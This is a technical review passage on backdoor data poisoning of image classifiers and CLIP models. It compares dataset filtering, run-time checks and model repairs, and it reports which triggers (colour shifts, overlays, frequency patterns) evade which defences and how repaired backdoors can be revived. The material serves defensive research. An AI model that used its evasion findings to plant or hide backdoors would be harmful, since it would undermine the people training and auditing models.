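The k-distance detected both whole-image triggers with an AUC of at least 99% with every encoder tested. SafeCLIP detected the patch fairly well, but on the whole-image triggers it did little better than guessing and sometimes did worse than guessing. SLOF is more sophisticated than k-distance but did clearly worse on the overlay with ViT-B-16. A few altered neighbours can lower SLOF sharply, as in the example, but the team did not establish that this was the cause.

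The results with ResNet-50 also held on two other collections of web images, CC12M and RedCaps, where k-distance scored at least 99.3% on both whole-image triggers.

Even when the AUC is high, most of the flagged images can be clean. With ResNet-50, a threshold that catches 95% of the Nashville images also flags 0.29% of the clean ones. In CC3M, that is about 6,700 clean images and 2,200 altered ones. For the overlay, the threshold flags only about 700 clean images. These false positives matter a lot to someone who wants to identify the attacker, but little to someone who will simply delete the flagged images.

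The search took about 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 11 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training CLIP on the suspect data, which took roughly 100 processor-hours per model. The defender can use ResNet-50 for the search and then train a different encoder on the cleaned data.

Correct captions make the search harder. When the attacker added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, k-distance scored 96.8% with ResNet-50 but 69.2% with ViT-B-16. Even with ResNet-50, catching 95% of the altered images meant flagging almost 13% of the clean ones. The team did not test correct captions with a filter or an overlay.

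### What remained after removing 10% of the data

To test filtering as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP on the rest. DAO is a version of SLOF that adjusts for how the data spread out around each image. The table compares the result with SafeCLIP and RoCLIP, two training methods that are meant to resist poisoned data without removing it in advance. All models used ResNet-50, and the figures are ASRs in percent.

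| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | After removing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nashville | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Overlay | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 |

All three defences worked against the patch, but those results alone would mislead a buyer. Against the overlay, filtering reduced the ASR to 0.6%, while both training methods left it above 50%.

Filtering brought most of the other triggers below 1%. Nashville remained at 9.6%, which is substantial, though the paper describes it as slightly higher. An attack that used Nashville, a patch and warping, each with its own target, remained at 15%.

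DAO can catch 95% of the Nashville images while flagging only 0.27% of the clean ones, so removing 10% of the data should have left no more than about 115 Nashville images. Either these were enough to maintain a weak backdoor, or the Nashville filter pushes some photos towards the target label even without a backdoor. The second explanation is plausible because Nashville makes pictures yellowish and the target was "banana". The clean-model baseline described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

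When the team added a training objective that compares images with one another, the attack success rate on the same cleaned data fell to 0.3%, so the yellow tint alone almost never triggered the backdoor.

Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. CLIP labelled 16.7% of clean ImageNet photos correctly before the Nashville images were removed and 16.1% afterwards. Both figures are low because CC3M is small for training CLIP. The team found that removing 5% of the data was generally enough, and that removing 1% was enough for the patch.

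### The birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in the original CC3M, to which they had added no triggers. Some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders with a message that the picture was no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Removing such images doesn't make a model worse, which helps explain why filtering did so little harm.

They also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than the share of patch images that had been enough to plant a backdoor. The team suspected that models trained on CC3M had learned the cake as a trigger by accident.

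To check, they adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a mask and pattern that made CLIP match any image to the cake caption. On their own model, the recovered trigger worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. When they repeated the search on a public OpenCLIP model trained on the related CC12M dataset, the trigger worked on 98.9%. As a control, they searched twice for a trigger for "a photo of great white shark", and the triggers they found worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images.

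The control was not quite equivalent, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake covering the whole image, while the shark searches started from random colours. A trigger that still covered much of the image with cake would fool a clean model too, so the success rates are stronger evidence of a backdoor if the final mask is small. Even so, the repeated caption and the result on a second model make an accidental backdoor likely. A group of outliers in a dataset therefore does not prove an attack, but it may be worth removing either way.

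### Newer ways to filter a dataset

Some recent methods avoid training a model on the suspect data first. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses an existing CLIP model to check the labels in a classification dataset. Each image gets the score

−log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that CLIP gives to the image's label y. If CLIP gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.001 for a photo of a dog, the score is 6.9. For a correctly labelled photo with a probability of 0.9, it is 0.1.

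This check looks for the false label instead of the trigger, so in principle it works for overlays and filters as well as patches. It becomes less reliable if the filter is strong enough to cause errors in CLIP. It also requires a clean CLIP model, and the birthday cake example shows that a defender cannot assume the model is clean. Clean-label attacks use no false labels, so detecting them requires a separate test.

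*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) assumes a small trigger. It divides each image into regions, crops them and passes the crops through the suspect CLIP model. It then looks for regions where the model's prediction does not match the object that a separate segmentation model finds. This can locate a patch, but an overlay or filter affects every crop, so there is no single region to identify as the trigger.

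TraceGuard, the 2026 method by Li, Xiao and colleagues, analyses patterns across the whole collection of images and texts. It uses public encoders to compute six measures, including whether similar-looking images have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs. A caption about bananas attached to hundreds of unrelated pictures would stand out on both of these. TraceGuard ranks the examples on each measure, finds those that rank highly on several, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

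Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the altered examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The strongest competing filter removed 46.9% of the altered examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. None of the 19 attacks is a standard overlay or colour filter. Several of TraceGuard's measures depend on the text, so it might detect such triggers when the attacker reuses a caption, but this is untested.

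The competing method listed as Detect-CLIP appears to be Huang and colleagues' detector. It found only 4.8% of the examples in a patch attack, although k-distance and SLOF had found the patch almost perfectly in the 2025 tests. The 2025 method uses features from a model trained on the poisoned data, while TraceGuard is meant to run before that training. If Detect-CLIP had to use features from a clean model, it would have had much less evidence of the attack.

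TraceGuard also has trouble with rare poison, the case in which the neighbour-based search works best. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of one attack, TraceGuard missed the altered examples at all four rates below 5%. Against another attack, it removed 91% of the altered examples but the ASR stayed at 94%, so a high removal rate does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. On clean data, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source collections and 20% in a mixed one, so a defender may wrongly conclude that a clean dataset has been poisoned.

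## Checking and cleaning images when the model is in use

Someone who runs a downloaded model can check each image before acting on the model's answer, or alter the image so that a trigger stops working. These run-time defences don't require the training data, but each relies on the trigger having a particular property. SentiNet and Februus look for the part of the image that determines the answer, so they rely on the trigger being in one place. STRIP mixes the image with others and relies on the trigger surviving the mixing better than the rest of the picture. Blurring, compression and similar changes work only if they damage the trigger more than the rest of the picture.

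### Looking for the region that decides the answer

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to produce a rough heatmap of the areas of an image that contributed most to its label. It cuts out the hottest area and pastes it onto 100 clean images. If most of them get the same label as the original image, the area may contain a trigger.

A large cut-out can also change the label just by hiding the object underneath. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in the same area. If the model stays confident with the noise in place, covering that area didn't hide much, so the content of the cut-out must have caused the errors.

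SentiNet worked well on a face-recognition model with a small square trigger, catching 99.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 0.3% of clean images. On a traffic-sign detector with a flower trigger, it caught 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean images. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which Chou and colleagues consider impractical for self-driving cars.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) used the same kind of heatmap to clean the image instead of rejecting it. It removes the hottest area, and a generative network fills the gap with what was probably there. On four datasets with patch triggers, this cut the ASR from 100% to 0.25% or less. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 points.

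A whole-image trigger has no small area for these methods to remove. Suppose the heatmap for a picture with an overlay covers 60% of the image. SentiNet would paste that 60% onto clean pictures, hiding most of their content. Noise over the same area would hide just as much, so the cut-out would look harmless. If the heatmap covered only a small area, the cut-out would contain only a fragment of the overlay, or a piece of the photo with unusual colours if the trigger were a filter, and that might not set off the backdoor.

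Chou and colleagues considered only triggers confined to a small, connected area. They found that large, partly transparent patches could escape detection and still work about 90% of the time. Doan and colleagues report that Februus handles triggers covering up to a quarter of the image, but they exclude noise-like perturbations and feature-space attacks from their claims.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested Februus on their own attack, FTrojan, in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. (They are not the team behind Neural Cleanse.) FTrojan adds a fixed, nearly invisible pattern to the whole image, like a very faint overlay. The figures are percentages.

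| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 97.6 | 22.2 | 88.6 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 10.6 | 99.6 | 76.7 |

Februus left most of the backdoor intact and made the CIFAR-10 model about as accurate as guessing among ten labels. The settings may partly explain the loss of accuracy. For each task, Doan and colleagues chose how much of the image to remove so that accuracy fell by less than two points, whereas the FTrojan team kept the default settings. A defender who tuned Februus would probably remove less of each image, which would preserve accuracy, but there is little reason to expect a lower ASR.

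The evidence on colour changes consists of example heatmaps. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a uniform colour shift as the trigger, and Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of the picture with or without it. FTrojan's heatmaps also looked like those of clean images, though they generally covered a somewhat larger area. An unusually broad heatmap might be a clue, but neither team tested it as a way to detect triggers.

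### Mixing the image with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on most triggers working on any image. It blends the incoming image with many clean ones and runs each mixture through the model. A classifier's prediction for two superimposed photos is normally uncertain, but if one carries a strong trigger, the model should keep returning the target label with confidence.

STRIP measures the model's uncertainty about each mixture by its entropy

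H = −Σ yᵢ·log₂(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the probability of label i. A model that is certain of one label has an entropy of 0, one split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1, and one split evenly among four has an entropy of 2. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and flags the image if the average is low. The score doesn't check whether the mixtures all get the same label, so a model that confidently gave each one a different label would also score close to 0.

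To set the threshold, the defender runs STRIP on clean images and decides how many false alarms to accept. With patch triggers and a false alarm rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs, and at most 1.85% on handwritten digits. They used 100 mixtures per image, but found that 10 were enough on traffic signs, which took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on a model that the defender can query but not inspect.

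Mixing weakens an overlay. If an image x carries an overlay k at a ratio of 0.2, averaging it with a clean image c gives

0.5·(0.8·x + 0.2·k) + 0.5·c = 0.4·x + 0.1·k + 0.5·c

The overlay's share has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. In the 2017 face-recognition experiments, the same reduction cut the ASR of one Hello Kitty backdoor from 83.0% to 37.3%, while another, planted with more images, stayed above 90%. A backdoor can therefore depend heavily on the overlay's strength, but these experiments did not test STRIP. They placed the overlay on one clear face, whereas STRIP blends two pictures into a blur, which may interfere less with the overlay.

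Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a backdoor triggered by a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, a ratio of 0.3. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.98%. The highest entropy for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two made no errors. That gap is narrow, but a defender who accepted a few false alarms could set the threshold higher to leave more margin above the triggered images.

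STRIP did much worse on FTrojan, missing 98% of the triggered traffic signs and 77.4% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, while wrongly flagging 4.1% and 11% of the clean ones. The FTrojan team suggests that superimposing images changes their frequencies too much for the trigger to work. The pattern is also very faint. Based on the team's measure of image quality, it typically changes a pixel value by about 2.3 out of 255, and mixing the image equally with another would halve that change. The Hello Kitty overlay, at a ratio of 0.3, could change a value by up to 76.

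STRIP's success therefore depends on whether the backdoor still works after mixing has weakened the trigger, not on whether the trigger covers the whole image. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) planted a nearly invisible trigger in one small square of the image, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped heavily. Faintness alone doesn't defeat STRIP either, since Gao and colleagues missed only 0.1% of images with a small trigger at 90% transparency. A defender cannot measure whether a backdoor survives mixing without knowing the trigger.

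Colour changes can fail this test too. If a trigger adds the same amount t to every pixel, averaging with a clean image gives

((x + t) + c) / 2 = (x + c) / 2 + t / 2

Blending in a second photo halves the colour shift and adds that photo's own colours. Jiang and colleagues found almost the same entropy distributions for clean images and images with their colour shift. They give only plots, without error rates, so this is weaker evidence than the FTrojan numbers.

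Attackers can also train a model to evade STRIP. Gao and colleagues added randomly labelled mixtures of triggered and clean images to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer had unusually low entropy. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels, so a defender could notice something wrong before seeing any triggered image. STRIP is also unreliable against triggers that work on only some classes, because mixing in images of other classes can stop the trigger from working.

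### Transforming every image

A defender can also transform every incoming image without first deciding whether it is suspicious. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a fine chequerboard that alternately adds and subtracts 10, a simple three-by-three blur shrinks the changes to about 1, because neighbouring squares nearly cancel out. A uniform colour shift passes through unchanged:

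blur(x + t) = blur(x) + t

Compressing an image as a JPEG, or shrinking it and adding a border, should have little effect on a uniform colour shift. JPEG compression discards fine detail but keeps the average colour of an area almost the same. Shrinking the image and adding a border moves a fixed pattern away from the pixels it occupied in the training images, but does not change the picture's colours.

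Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models, with a poisoning rate of 5% for their own attack. They measured the shift in LUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour. They searched for a shift that a partly trained model learned easily, within limits that kept the pictures natural-looking. Even randomly chosen shifts reached an ASR of 84% to 92% on four datasets, so a defender shouldn't assume the attack needs careful optimisation.

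The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after each of three defences. DeepSweep briefly retrains the model on transformed images and also transforms incoming images. ShrinkPad shrinks each image by two pixels and adds a black border. The last column shows the ASR after JPEG compression at 75% quality.

| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 54.6 | 75.2 | 41.6 |
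| Overlay | 96.0 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Warping | 96.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 13.1 |
| Reflection | 92.5 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 44.6 |
| Instagram filter | 99.1 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 23.2 |
| Uniform colour shift | 97.6 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 96.9 |

The colour shift survived all three defences. The overlay was fragile, as expected of a fixed pattern that has to line up with the pixels. The Instagram filter survived the shrinking but not the compression, which is surprising because JPEG should preserve most of a colour change. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between the colour shift and the Instagram filter to their search, which selects for an effective trigger, while the Instagram filter is fixed. Alternatively, the model may have learned some fine detail of the filter, such as sharpening, instead of its colours.

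These defences also reduced accuracy. For the model with the colour shift, accuracy on clean images fell from 89.8% to 86.2% with ShrinkPad, 85.5% with DeepSweep and 81.8% with JPEG, which barely affected the backdoor.

The attack also got past Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures, but it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 71.7% to 69.1% at a 5% poisoning rate and to 66.5% at a 10% rate.

### Countering a colour shift

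Jiang and colleagues tried two countermeasures aimed at colour. One applied a random colour shift to each incoming image. Over 50 runs, the attack success rate sometimes dropped sharply and sometimes stayed high. The random shift helped only when it opposed the attacker's. In other cases it could strengthen the trigger and lower accuracy on clean images.

The other countermeasure varied the hue and saturation of the training images by up to 30%, so that the model would rely less on colour. The ASR on CIFAR-10 still ranged from 82% to 97%, depending on the colour space of the attacker's shift. For the LUV shift, the countermeasure reduced the ASR from 97.6% to 91.1% and clean accuracy from 89.8% to 88.2%.

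Colour normalisation would be more direct. If a defender subtracts each image's average colour, a uniform shift disappears:

(x + t) − average(x + t) = x − average(x)

Adding 15 to every red value in an image raises its average red from, for example, 120 to 135, and subtracting the average removes the extra 15. The removal is exact only if no value has reached the limit of its range and the defender works in the attacker's colour space. A uniform shift in LUV is generally not uniform in red, green and blue, so subtracting the average red, green and blue values would leave part of it behind. Part of a contrast filter would also remain, because the filter changes how far the pixels lie from the average.

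Normalisation also removes colour that the model may need. A picture that is mostly blue sea would lose much of its blue, and a close-up of a red sign much of its red. The existing model was not trained on normalised images, so the defender would probably have to retrain it. Jiang and colleagues tested two other countermeasures but not normalisation, so their results don't measure how much it would lower accuracy or the ASR.

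### Blurring away a small patch

Transformations work better on PASTA's trigger. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, and the trigger is a faint pattern in one of them. The attacker can put it in any square, or in several at once to strengthen it. The PASTA team tested their attack with Gaussian blurs, which give nearby pixels more weight than distant ones. The table shows the ASR in percent after blurring. Before blurring, it was at least 99.6% in every case.

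| Squares with the trigger | CIFAR-10, 3×3 blur | CIFAR-10, 5×5 blur | ImageNet subset, 3×3 blur | ImageNet subset, 5×5 blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 91.2 | 27.5 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| One, random | 78.3 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 0.8 |
| Ten, fixed | 100 | 82.2 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Ten, random | 99.8 | 61.3 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| Twenty, random | 100 | 67.6 | 99.2 | 5.7 |

Repeating the trigger made it resistant to the weaker blur, and partly resistant to the stronger one on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, the stronger blur cut the ASR below 6% even with twenty copies. Blurring was therefore an effective defence there, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than 1.6 points in every test. The same blur would leave a uniform colour shift almost untouched, so these results on faint patches are not evidence that blurring protects against filters.

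### Checking an image's frequencies

A defender can also look for traces that a trigger leaves in an image's frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) compares the average frequencies of clean and triggered images. Natural photos have most of their energy at low frequencies, so an unusual amount at high frequencies can reveal a trigger that is hard to see. The PASTA paper describes the resulting detector as learning from labelled examples to tell clean images from triggered ones.

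The DCT of an overlay image is the same mixture as the image itself:

DCT(x') = (1 − α)·DCT(x) + α·DCT(k)

Suppose a photo has a value of 2 at some high frequency and a noise pattern has a value of 50. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the mixed image's value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6, which stands out. At a ratio of 0.02, it is about 3, which could easily be normal variation. A smooth overlay has little energy at high frequencies, so it would leave much less trace than noise even at the higher ratio.

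A uniform colour shift is hard to detect because it changes an image's average colour but not the differences between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 200 and 100, adding 15 to both raises their average from 150 to 165 but leaves their difference at 100. In the full DCT, the shift changes only the value that represents the average of each colour. This average varies widely between ordinary photos, so it rarely identifies a triggered image. A filter that raises contrast by 20% makes all the other DCT values 20% larger but keeps their proportions the same, so the image resembles a photo that had more contrast originally.

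FTrojan leaves a trace by changing one middle and one high frequency in the image's colour channels. The FTrojan team included the middle frequency because blurring could erase a trigger that relied only on high ones. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that the trigger remains visible in the frequency domain, yet the FTrojan team found that existing anomaly-detection methods did not identify the triggered images. Both findings can hold because a pattern can be clear to someone who compares images with and without the trigger, but hard to detect in a single image when the defender doesn't know which frequency to check.

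An attacker can also design a trigger to avoid this kind of check. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* describes earlier work that smoothed the trigger with a low-pass filter so that it left no unusual high-frequency traces. A smooth trigger would also be harder to remove by blurring.

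## Removing the backdoor from a trained model

A defender who finds a backdoor may still want to keep the model, because training a new one is expensive or the training data is unavailable. A repair changes the model's weights so that the trigger stops working while accuracy on ordinary images stays high. Repairs often cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a known trigger to a few percent, but several studies since 2024 have found that part of the backdoor can remain in the repaired model.

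### Four ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model a little further on clean, correctly labelled images. This may not remove the backdoor, because training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the model's outputs on those images. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean images, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights.

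*Fine-Pruning* (2018) tries to remove the neurons that carry the backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the model, switches off the neurons that respond least, and then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. In the paper's tests, this completely disabled most backdoors that had a fixed target label. In a traffic-sign attack that aimed only to cause errors, it cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29%. When the attacker had planned for pruning, the rate fell from 90% to 37%.

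Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD), use two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images and then freezes it as the "teacher". The other copy, the "student", starts with the backdoored weights. It trains on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds at each position in the picture. NAD computes the map by squaring the activations of all the layer's channels at a position and adding them up:

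A = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C²

For example, two channels with activations of 3 and 1 give 10. The student then minimises

L + β·D

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss, D is the distance between the two copies' maps after scaling, and β sets how much the maps matter.

Li and colleagues argue that adding up the channels lets NAD correct backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. The formula supports this only for neurons that respond at least weakly, because the slope of F² is zero when F is zero, so the map gives no direct correction to a completely inactive neuron.

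Unlearning requires a trigger, either captured or recovered by a scanner. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on these along with unmodified clean images. This reverses the poisoning because the trigger now appears on images of every class with the correct labels.

Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD make no explicit assumption about the trigger's shape, but unlearning relies heavily on one if the trigger comes from a scanner. A scanner limited to a mask and pattern cannot reproduce a black-and-white filter, so the defender would be training the model to ignore a different change from the one the attacker used.

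### Patches and overlays under the same repairs

Li and colleagues compared the first three repairs on a small network, giving each one 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The table covers four of their six attacks. Each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy, in percent.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate (%) | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
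| Patch | 10 | 100 / 85.7 | 17.2 / 81.2 | 99.7 / 81.1 | 4.8 / 81.2 |
| Overlay of noise, ratio 0.2 | 10 | 100 / 85.0 | 36.6 / 81.2 | 93.6 / 81.1 | 4.0 / 81.7 |
| Wave pattern | 8 | 99.9 / 84.4 | 9.2 / 81.3 | 74.3 / 81.6 | 2.5 / 82.0 |
| Reflection (traffic signs) | 8 | 95.2 / 82.4 | 14.4 / 80.3 | 63.5 / 80.6 | 3.2 / 80.7 |

Whole-image triggers were not consistently harder to remove than the patch. Fine-tuning was less effective against the overlay than against the patch, but more effective against the waves and the reflection. Fine-Pruning did badly on all four. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network's small last layer, where the same neurons probably handled both clean images and the backdoor.

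The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on how the team varied the training images. The overlay's attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 99.1% with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, but fell to 15.3% with Cutout, which hides a small square of each image. Fine-tuning results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the images were varied.

NAD's results may be somewhat optimistic because the team chose β separately for each attack, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure which value works best. The team suggests that such a defender raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. NAD also needs enough clean data, since the average ASR across the six attacks was still 35.9% with 1% of the training set but close to zero with 20%.

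A larger comparison found overlays more stubborn. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. They score each defence by

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. In the table above, NAD would score 0.96 on the overlay and Fine-Pruning 0.51. At a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences in the benchmark scored high on the patch, but the overlay kept scores low on all four datasets.

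A backdoor can be easier to remove when more of the training data is poisoned. As the poisoning rate increased, the ASR after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or the unlearning step of Neural Cleanse, again with 5% of the data, tended to rise at first and then fall sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. This explanation may not apply to ordinary overlays, because their evidence comes from a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, that attack has to alter every picture in the target class, which could explain the poor fit by itself.

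Results on small pictures are also a poor guide to large models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of defences, with their default settings, against a patch, an overlay, warping and two other attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photos, NAD cut the ASR of the simpler triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. On ImageNet, it ruined clean accuracy with every network design. The team acknowledges that tuning might have helped, but a defender would have to tune NAD without knowing the trigger.

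### What is known about filters

BackdoorBench's 20 attacks include overlays, reflections, warping and reduced colour depth, but no Instagram-type filter. Repairs using FeatureRE and BEAGLE, two scanners described earlier, cut the attack success rate of some filter backdoors to 5% or less, but both repairs depend on the scanner finding a good substitute for the filter. These results don't show how well fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or NAD would work on the same models.

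A filter also makes the result of a repair harder to interpret, because a repaired model may misclassify filtered pictures just as a clean one does. The tester therefore needs the clean-model baseline described earlier. Wu and colleagues also measure how many triggered images the repaired model classifies correctly. For a strong filter, the realistic goal is to match a clean model's accuracy on filtered pictures.

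### How quickly a repaired model relearns the trigger

A model that has truly lost its backdoor should learn the trigger no faster than a model that never had one. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this as a test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models at a 5% poisoning rate, repaired the models, and then briefly trained them on 1,000 images. Only five of those images carried the patch. In the overlay test, only one image carried the overlay.

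Most of the repairs were newer than those above. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are more elaborate forms of fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF recovers a trigger and unlearns it. The table gives ASRs in percent.

| Repair | Patch, after repair | Patch, after relearning | Overlay, after repair | Overlay, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no repair | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
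| ANP | 4.2 | 100 | 0.3 | 54.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 | 100 | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| FST | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 99.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 | 100 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Unlearning the exact trigger | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Every repair succeeded by the usual measures. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 100% to below 6%, and clean accuracy stayed above 92%, compared with 94.0% for the patch model and 94.8% for the overlay model before repair. But a single overlay image among 1,000 training images restored most of the overlay backdoors, while the clean model barely learned the trigger from the same data.

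Unlearning the attacker's exact trigger held up, but a defender rarely has it. BTI-DBF used a recovered trigger instead, and its repair collapsed.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

(1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% by the time t dropped below 0.5. When the model had been repaired by unlearning the exact trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. The other repairs had apparently moved the weights only just far enough to stop the trigger.

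The team used this to develop PAM, a method meant to improve unlearning with a recovered trigger. PAM computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired weights farther from that model. After relearning, the ASR was 3.9% for the patch and 2.7% for the overlay. PAM needs a usable recovered trigger, and the team did not test it on a filter.

An attacker normally cannot retrain the defender's model, so the relearning test measures what remains in the model more than what an outsider could do. But Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the weights, by adding small, image-specific changes to pictures that already carried the trigger. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports similar results, though its method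 worked less well when the defender added noise to each query. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found its own repair vulnerable too, although the revived ASR stayed below 50% in half the cases.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) examines whether a repaired model still responds to changes that look nothing like the original trigger. It starts from the idea, described earlier, that many different changes can move an image into the same backdoor region of feature values.

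To locate the region, the team averaged a model's features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a "backdoor direction". Using a model with a patch backdoor, they then shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along this direction, without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

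The last layer computes each label's score from a weighted sum of the features, so any two changes to the picture that move the features in the same way have the same effect on the scores. Suppose one unit of movement along the backdoor direction adds 5 to the target label's score and 0.2 to every other score. A patch, an overlay or any other change that moves the features two units in that direction then adds 10 to the target's score and 0.4 to the others. Unlearning may stop the original trigger from moving the features without changing how the last layer responds when something else moves them.

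The team planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models: a patch, a Hello Kitty overlay at a ratio of 0.2, WaNet's warping, and Input-Aware, which generates a different pattern for each image. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The backdoors hardly affected accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ResNet-18 model with the patch backdoor scored 78.9% at the 10% poisoning rate, compared with 79.0% for a model without a backdoor.

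They then used NAD and BAN to repair ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and it used 5% of the training data. NAD's teacher was a model trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset. Few defenders have such a model, and those who do could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. The figures are ASRs in percent.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
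|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Overlay | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

With ten classes, an attack success rate of about 10% is chance level, so both repairs seemed to have worked in nearly every case. But the alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. The results for these two repairs don't include clean accuracy.

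The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate for alternative triggers, more than 90% after defences had reduced the original trigger to chance. Its charts show that alternative triggers often stayed highly effective on all three datasets after the team unlearned the original trigger. The rates above 90% that it lists as numbers come from a different experiment, in which the team unlearned an alternative trigger instead. On CIFAR-10, new alternative triggers then worked on at least 95% of images for the patch, overlay and warping backdoors. But the unlearning had failed, since the trigger it was meant to remove still worked more than 95% of the time.

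A more serious limitation is that the 2026 study reports no test of the alternative triggers on clean models, though it checked that the original triggers had almost no effect on them. Someone with access to a model can often find a small change to a picture that makes even a clean model misclassify it. The first version of Min and colleagues' image-specific changes also fooled a clean model, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this. Some of the 63% to 87% may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor. The alternative triggers did move the features along the backdoor direction, but this is weaker evidence of a link to the backdoor because the team's search rewarded that movement.

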